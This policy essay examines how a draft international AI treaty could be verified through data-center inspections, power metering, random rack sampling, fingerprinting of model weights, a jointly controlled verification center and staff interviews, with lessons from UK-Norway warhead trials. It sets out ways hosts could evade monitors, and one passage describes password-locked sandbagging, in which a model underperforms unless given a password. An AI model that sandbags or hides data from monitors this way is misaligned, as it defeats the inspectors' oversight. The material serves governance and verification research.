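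Measuring power could partly replace measuring size. An H100 uses about 700 watts at full power, so a covered cabinet drawing no more than 5,000 watts can be running at most seven of them at full power. Inspectors could clip a meter to the cabinet's supply cable without uncovering it. The meter would not detect chips that were switched off, and the host could reduce the chips' power use during the visit, so metering would have to continue after the inspectors left. Owners could avoid much of the difficulty by keeping unrelated computers in another room, as the draft treaty encourages.

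Limits on who enters could be applied to data centers with less loss to verification, at least for counting chips, because an inspector can read serial numbers without understanding how the cluster works. Checking for tampering requires a hardware engineer, who would also learn the most from the layout, much like the nuclear scientist on the British team.

Unlike the Chemical Weapons Convention, the draft treaty does not bar nationals of the requesting state from the inspection team. It also requires American and Chinese inspectors to be present to approve the larger training runs it permits, so each country would have its main rival's officials in its data centers. Andersson Sundén and colleagues prefer a new international inspectorate modeled on the OPCW. They warn that it would struggle to keep staff, because inspectors at existing agencies earn $80,000 to $130,000 a year, while senior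 engineers on leading AI models may earn $500,000 to $3 million. Data center owners might reasonably worry that inspectors will soon leave to work for competitors.

Part X also lets a host log off computers and turn off displays. In a data center, unlike in most chemical plants, the computers are what the inspectors have come to check. With everything off, inspectors could still count servers and read labels, but they could not tell a working machine from a dummy. They would also lose any evidence of what the chips had been computing, which is harder to check than their number. A sensible compromise would be to blank the operators' screens and log off customers' systems while a technician starts the servers the inspectors choose and runs a standard test as they watch.

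### Choosing racks at random

Random selection may be the chemical inspection measure that transfers best to AI data centers. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) suggests inspecting only the largest clusters, and only "randomly chosen chips/racks" within them, to check for tampering with the remote monitoring. This would protect trade secrets because inspectors would never see most of the site. Random selection also suits racks because, like bunkers, they look alike and do similar work.

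Suppose a data center has 5,000 racks, and the owner has altered the monitoring devices in 50 of them. If inspectors choose 200 racks at random, 4% of the total, they have about an 87% chance of picking at least one altered rack, by the formula used earlier for the British zones. They would need to inspect about 290 racks to raise the chance to 95%.

Inspectors are less likely to pick an altered rack if the owner has altered fewer of them. The chance falls to 34% with ten altered racks and 4% with one. But fewer racks would also take longer to reach the draft treaty's training limit. Fifty racks of 72 chips each hold 3,600 chips, which could reach the limit in just over three days even if they were no faster than H100s. At that speed, a single rack could also reach it, but would need more than five months, which gives inspectors time to come back. If they drew a fresh sample of 200 every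 month, they would have a 39% chance of picking that one rack within a year.

These figures assume that inspectors recognize every alteration they look at. If they miss half, the 87% falls to about 64%. If two inspectors needed half an hour to examine each rack carefully, 200 racks would take them 100 hours, more than the 84 hours Part X allows for a whole inspection. Five pairs could finish in 20 hours.

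As with the British zones, the owner could leave a room off the rack map, so inspectors would have to compare the map with the building and its power supply. They should also go straight to the racks they draw for inspection, because staff could restore the devices in 50 racks overnight more easily than they could empty a bunker.

Avellar and Grunewald describe a variant that requires no visit. The authorities ask an owner at short notice to send back particular chips, and an owner who has smuggled them away cannot comply. Inspectors learn nothing about the building's layout, but the owner has to take working chips out of service. Under managed access, a host that refused entry to a hall could offer this as an alternative.

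### What the owners could lose

The British hosts used random selection partly to hide how many weapons they had. That benefit would largely disappear in a data center, because the owner has to declare the number of chips. The draft treaty's register would also include the connections between chips. Daley lists some details that inspections would reveal but a register leaves out: how quickly a state can bring computing power into use, where the bottlenecks are, which facilities do national security work and how a leading laboratory organizes its training.

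Many data centers rent out their machines, so an inspection could also expose their customers. A label on a locked cage or an unusually guarded room could reveal that a bank or an intelligence agency is one of them. Covers would easily hide the label but not the guarded room, which the owner would have to explain if the inspectors asked.

Sabotage is the most serious concern, and the draft treaty gives owners reason to fear it. If there is credible evidence that a state is trying to develop superintelligence in breach of the treaty, the draft allows other members to sabotage its AI work through cyberattacks, seize its chips or destroy them by military force as a last resort. Scher and colleagues say that one advantage of gathering chips in a few declared buildings is that they would be easier to disable. An inspector who notes which pumps cool the hall or where the power cables enter has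 therefore collected information that a military planner could use.

This objection is weaker than it looks for the largest sites, because their locations and substations are already visible from space. The interior is more sensitive, but inspectors could often count chips without seeing the control room or the backup power supply, so a host could reasonably close both to them. But if inspectors rely on power readings to check covered cabinets, they need to know that no second cable bypasses the meter. To prove this, the owner would have to reveal some of the wiring that a saboteur would most like to see.

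Daley would also require that the host be able to verify what information the monitors collected, kept and passed on. Part X gives the host no such check. The rule could work for a meter with a sealed memory, but with a human visitor the host would still have to rely on escorts, covers and a short route.

Nobody appears to have published a trial in which inspectors tested such rules at an AI data center. Belfield proposed trial inspections as the last of five steps towards an international AI agency, and in August 2026 Daley was still calling for exercises to find out what monitoring systems detect and what information they leak. The inspection in the Super Micro case is useful evidence about dishonest hosts, but it concerned export controls and was not an experiment.

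A company could run the two tests missing from the British trials. It could secretly alter some racks, or none, before engineers from another firm inspected the data center. After the inspection, it could ask the engineers to draw the layout and mark its weak points.

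## Inspecting AI workloads and laboratories

Inspectors cannot determine what a data center has been computing by counting its chips. The same chips can train a new AI model or use an existing one to answer customers' questions. To find out which, inspectors may need to examine the files the owner most wants to keep secret: the code, the training data and the model's weights, which are the numbers the model learned during training.

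### When the secret is also the evidence

A critic could turn this difficulty into an argument against managed access in AI laboratories:

1. Managed access works only if the host can hide its secrets without hiding the evidence of a breach.
2. In an AI laboratory, the code, training data and weights are both the secret and the evidence.
3. Managed access therefore cannot work there.

Chemical inspections fit the first premise fairly well. Nerve agent is separate from a missile's guidance system, so a host can cover the guidance system and still let inspectors test for the agent. But the premise is too strong, because a host may also let a machine or a trusted person examine the secret and report only whether it breaks the rules. Whether the second premise is true depends on what the agreement forbids.

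If an AI treaty limits the size of training runs, inspectors can sometimes check compliance without opening a file, by calculating how much computation the chips could have done. The draft treaty from Scher and colleagues sets the limit at 10^24 operations. By the draft's figures, 16 H100 chips need two years to reach that limit, so if they have been running for six months, they cannot have reached it, whatever they were computing. But 10,000 chips can reach it in 28 hours. They could complete 25 forbidden runs in a month, and the owner could claim that they had spent the month serving customers.

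Inspectors would then have to distinguish training from ordinary use. *Verification for International AI Governance*, a 2025 report by Harack, Trager and colleagues in a group led by Oxford researchers, describes this as very difficult even with detailed data on how the hardware is used. An owner could also split one large run into a thousand small jobs. Power readings help. Averaged over time, they show roughly how much computing took place and sometimes what kind. But a meter that takes 1,000 readings a second can leak the data that a chip is processing.

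Governments could avoid some of this by regulating something less sensitive. Harack and colleagues discuss limits on how owners may connect their chips, which would make very large models slower and more expensive to train. Inspectors would check the hardware without needing to see any code. Harack and colleagues cite a calculation that such limits could raise the cost of a forbidden training run about a hundredfold, but they doubt that the limits could amount to a complete ban. The limits would also hamper lawful work.

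The argument is strongest against inspections for banned research. The draft treaty would prohibit work on more efficient training methods, because better methods let a developer achieve more within the size limit. Inspectors would be looking for an idea, and the code that records it may be the laboratory's most valuable secret. Even a yes-or-no test for a certain algorithm would show them something about how the laboratory trains its models, and a series of such tests could show them a great deal.

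Scher and colleagues would look for traces of banned research in permitted work. Under their draft, training runs of between 10^22 and 10^24 operations need approval and may use only methods on an official list. An unlisted method in the code would suggest that somebody had done restricted research. But smaller runs need no approval, and 16 H100s take about a week to reach 10^22 operations. A researcher could test many ideas at that scale without showing anyone the code.

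If a company may have stolen a rival's model, or kept one that it promised to delete, inspectors can check for an exact copy without seeing the model's contents. They compare cryptographic fingerprints, which are short strings of characters that a computer calculates from a file. Two files with the same fingerprint are virtually certain to be identical. The evidence can therefore be separated from the secret, so the second premise is false.

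Inspectors would still have trouble finding the copy. Changing a single weight gives the file a new fingerprint. A model with a trillion two-byte weights takes up two terabytes, which fits on a pocket-sized drive. The owner can also keep copies in other countries. Harack and colleagues consider it extremely difficult to prove that data has not been copied.

### What an owner can delete in five days

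A state can have 120 hours before inspectors enter an undeclared site, which is more than enough time to move or delete files. A connection of 10 gigabits per second can send a two-terabyte model in about 27 minutes, or 270 such models in 120 hours. The inspectors at the gates would not notice the transfer, because they are watching for trucks. Deleting files can be even faster, because if the files are encrypted, the owner only has to destroy the key.

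Shorter notice would not solve this, because even the draft treaty's limit of 24 hours would leave time to send the model more than 50 times. Some evidence would survive, such as the power company's meter readings and the invoices for the chips, but it would show how much computing the site could do, not what the chips had computed.

A better approach is to collect evidence before anyone makes an accusation. In one scheme that Harack and colleagues describe, equipment on the data center's network calculates fingerprints of the data passing through it and sends them to the other government. The owner keeps the data, and the fingerprints reveal nothing about its contents. If the owner later produces an altered record, it will not match the original fingerprint. If the owner has deleted the record, an agreement could treat the failure to produce it as a breach in itself.

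Delay would then do less harm than in a chemical inspection, where it gives a violator time to clean up, because an owner cannot change a fingerprint that another government already holds. An honest owner would benefit from waiting, because its secrets lose value with age. The Oxford-led group suggests that states could begin with a long interval between fingerprint and disclosure and shorten it as they gain confidence. It also warns that the original record might be false, and that nobody will find out unless inspectors open some of the records, ideally at random.

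Chips that train a model together exchange so much data that recording all of it is impractical, so the equipment would record only what enters and leaves each group of dozens or hundreds of chips. Inspectors would also have to check that data could not leave the group by another route. Even then, an owner might hide information in the last digits of numbers that look like random noise.

The larger weakness is that the recording equipment has to be installed beforehand. Owners could do this at declared data centers, but a hidden cluster would have no such records, and challenge inspections matter most at undeclared sites. Inspectors could not make up for the missing records by monitoring the network when they arrive, because they would first have to examine the hardware inside.

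### British and Norwegian exercises with a secret bomb

Britain and Norway have rehearsed inspections in which the inspected object was secret. A state that dismantles a nuclear warhead may want to prove it to others, but it cannot let foreign inspectors look at the warhead, because that would endanger its security and could breach the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty by helping other countries build one. The two governments began working on this problem in 2007. *The United Kingdom-Norway initiative* (2010), their paper for a conference of the treaty's members, describes their first exercises.

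Norway, which has no nuclear weapons, played a nuclear power called Torland, and Britain, which has them, played Luvania, a country without them. In the scenario, Torland had announced that it would dismantle its last ten "Odin" bombs and invited Luvania to follow one of them through the process. The exercises took place at a mock weapons laboratory in Norway, with radioactive cobalt in place of plutonium. VERTIC, a non-governmental organization that works on verification, observed the exercises.

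The British inspectors made a preparatory visit in December 2008 and returned in June 2009 for the dismantlement. Before they entered the secure area, the hosts took their phones and watches and searched each inspector with a metal detector. The hosts also covered sensitive equipment and supplied all the instruments. The inspectors had to write their notes on numbered pads, and the hosts reviewed the notes.

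The inspectors tried to keep track of the bomb's core without seeing it. They checked the rooms for other radioactive material and sealed possible exits. They put glue mixed with glitter on each seal. The glitter formed a random pattern that the hosts could not easily copy, and the inspectors later compared photographs of the patterns.

The two countries had jointly designed an "information barrier" to check the sealed containers. A detector measured the radiation from a container, and a processor compared it with what the host had declared. The device showed a green light if they matched and a red light if not, then deleted the measurements. The inspectors used it four times and got a green light each time.

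The hosts believed that they had protected their secrets, and the inspectors were highly confident that the declared object had passed through the whole process. But the inspectors could not confirm that the object had been an Odin bomb at the start, because the green light showed only that the container held the right kind of radioactive material. Norway and the United Kingdom call this the "initialization problem" and did not solve it.

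The exercise also showed some familiar weaknesses of managed access. The inspectors could not seal covered tools that the staff needed for the dismantlement, and a cover might have concealed a container for smuggling material out. Some seals peeled off the painted walls. The hosts had too few escorts, so some inspectors could have taken measurements unsupervised. Because answers that are harmless individually can together reveal a secret, the two governments suggested that hosts agree to requests only in principle until they have seen all the requests.

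In a December 2010 exercise, Norway inspected a building at the Atomic Weapons Establishment, where Britain makes its warheads. The exercise covered only a preparatory visit, and the organizers told the British hosts to put security first and not to volunteer help. *The United Kingdom-Norway Initiative* (2015), by Norway and the United Kingdom, reports that the hosts withheld the building's plans and would not discuss how the warhead containers were made. The Norwegians left with an incomplete picture of the site and could not work out how to use the radiation detector in a way the hosts could not cheat.

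The two governments concluded that foreign inspectors can enter such facilities without compromising their secrets, but that ad hoc visits are unlikely to be of much value because a cautious host will restrict them heavily. They recommended several visits and detailed procedures agreed in advance. That counts against relying on challenge inspections for AI laboratories, since a challenge inspection is an ad hoc visit to a host that may be hostile. The evidence is limited, though, because the organizers had instructed the hosts to be unhelpful in 2010 and, as in the earlier chemical trials, neither exercise included a planned attempt to cheat. The inspectors' confidence in 2009 is therefore weak evidence that they would have detected cheating.

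In 2012 the team tested the information barrier on real plutonium at Dounreay, a nuclear site in Scotland, and then modified it to improve its accuracy. By then it could check whether the proportions of two forms of plutonium were typical of weapons. In 2015 Norway and the United Kingdom still described it as a research tool.

AI inspectors would also have an initialization problem, because a company could show them a harmless model while using a different one. Unlike the warhead inspectors' green light, which many objects could produce, a fingerprint identifies a file exactly. If the data center had recorded a model's fingerprint during training and whenever the company used it, inspectors could confirm that they were testing the right model.

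### A data center under joint control

Harack and colleagues propose what amounts to an information barrier for AI. The two sides would build a small data center together, preferably in a neutral country, and use it only for checking. It would work like this:

1. Both sides inspect the hardware in the host's data center and in the neutral one, and then monitor it.
2. While the host's chips work, the equipment around them sends fingerprints of the data to the other side.
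3. The host later brings the full records to the neutral center in encrypted form, and a computer checks them against the fingerprints.
4. The inspecting side supplies tests, for example of whether a training run used forbidden data.
5. The computer runs the tests and tells both sides only the results. It then deletes the records.

In principle, this refutes the argument that the secret and the evidence are inseparable, because the computer processes both without showing either to the inspectors. The design relies on "confidential computing", a set of chip features that keep data hidden during processing and let outsiders check which program is running. Some AI chips, including the H100, already have these features.

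An inspecting state could use the tests to spy. For example, it might test whether a military model recognizes a certain camouflage pattern, and so learn how to hide its tanks from the model. The host would therefore want to read the tests before they run, but it could then prepare a model that passes them. The Oxford-led group suggests several partial remedies, such as having neutral states check the tests, but leaves the problem unsolved.

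A host could also deceive inspectors during tests by training a model to perform poorly unless the user enters a password, so that the model seems too weak to break the rules. Inspectors might detect this by examining the training code, but that again raises the problem of showing them the code.

In 2025, the group judged that governments could not yet verify rules on what data centers compute, but probably could after a few years of serious effort. A crash program for a small number of important data centers might take about one year, and a sturdier system covering more of them might take one to three years. These are informed guesses, since nobody had built such a system. The group also wrote that it was not yet clear whether a jointly verified data center was possible at all, and that no civilian AI data center was thought to be secure against a capable state. Baker and colleagues likewise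 expected that owners could get around the technical methods until researchers had made substantial progress.

If a center for testing code existed, it would fit well into managed access. A host that refused to show its code during a challenge inspection could offer to have it tested there as another way to address the suspicion. Both sides would have to build and check the center beforehand, because an inspection lasts only a few days.

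### Interviews with staff

People remember what they worked on even after the files are gone. Scher and colleagues would rely on interviews and whistleblowers to enforce their proposed ban on research. They estimate that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to contribute to such research. Baker and colleagues consider both methods relatively simple and quick to introduce, but are uncertain how effective they would be. Whistleblowing depends on how many people are involved in a violation and how loyal they are, while interviews depend on whether those people can lie undetected.

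A secret project is more likely to be revealed when more people know of it. If each person independently has a 5% chance of revealing it, the chance that at least one will talk is 79% when 30 people know and 23% when five know. A government would therefore keep the group small and choose loyal people, who would each be less likely to talk. A project may also need fewer people than before, because AI systems are taking over more of the research. These systems can leave written logs of their work, which would be useful to inspectors if the owner were required to keep them.

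Harack and colleagues doubt that interviews would work where the stakes are high. A government could keep people with relevant knowledge away from the inspectors, or threaten their families. The separability problem is also acute in interviews, because an engineer who answers questions about banned research may reveal lawful secrets in the same sentence.

The group considers a more limited arrangement in which every member of a designated team regularly travels to a neutral place and gives a single answer, in effect yes or no, on whether the government is complying. The answers would be combined before anyone saw them. This would protect the secrets and the staff, but a government could still leave people who worked on a prohibited project off the team.

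### Whether inspectors on site can replace missing technology

Scher and colleagues want to start with human inspectors because, they argue, remote methods are at an early stage and chip owners could evade them, for instance by not updating the software on their chips. Their draft gives inspectors continuing physical access to the chips. They expect to need fewer inspections once tamper-resistant monitoring is available.

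The owner of a training run that needs approval would have to submit all the code and data in advance. The treaty's technical staff could examine them under supervision, with a log of who had looked at what. The American and Chinese inspectors who approve each run could not take away any data or storage devices. Having inspectors there before the work begins largely removes the problem of delay at declared sites, but it is much more intrusive than a challenge inspection.

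Harack and colleagues agree that inspectors should visit the machine halls. They think a person walking through one is very unlikely to learn anything highly sensitive beyond the layout, the equipment and its connections, which inspectors have come to check anyway. Because there are millions of AI chips, inspectors could examine a data center thoroughly once and then recheck only small parts of it.

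Letting inspectors read code calls for much more caution than letting them check hardware, because a person's memory can't be wiped after a test as a computer's can. Nobody can memorize a trillion weights, so an inspector who glances at them learns almost nothing, but a new training method may be simple enough to remember and explain to a colleague. A ban on removing storage devices therefore protects the weights better than the ideas. Physical access is a reasonable stopgap for checking hardware but a poor one for checking research.

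The Oxford-led group would use human readers mainly for disputes that automated tests cannot settle. These readers would work at the neutral center, see only what the host had agreed to show, and report only whether the host had complied with the rules. Afterwards, they might be barred for some years from working for any government or leading AI company. In an extreme case, they might have to live in isolation for years, which the group considers unworkable in most circumstances.

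Microsoft and Huawei offer a commercial precedent by letting governments examine some of their secret code in tightly controlled rooms. But those companies benefit from reassuring governments that may buy their products, whereas an AI laboratory under inspection might be showing its code to its main rival.
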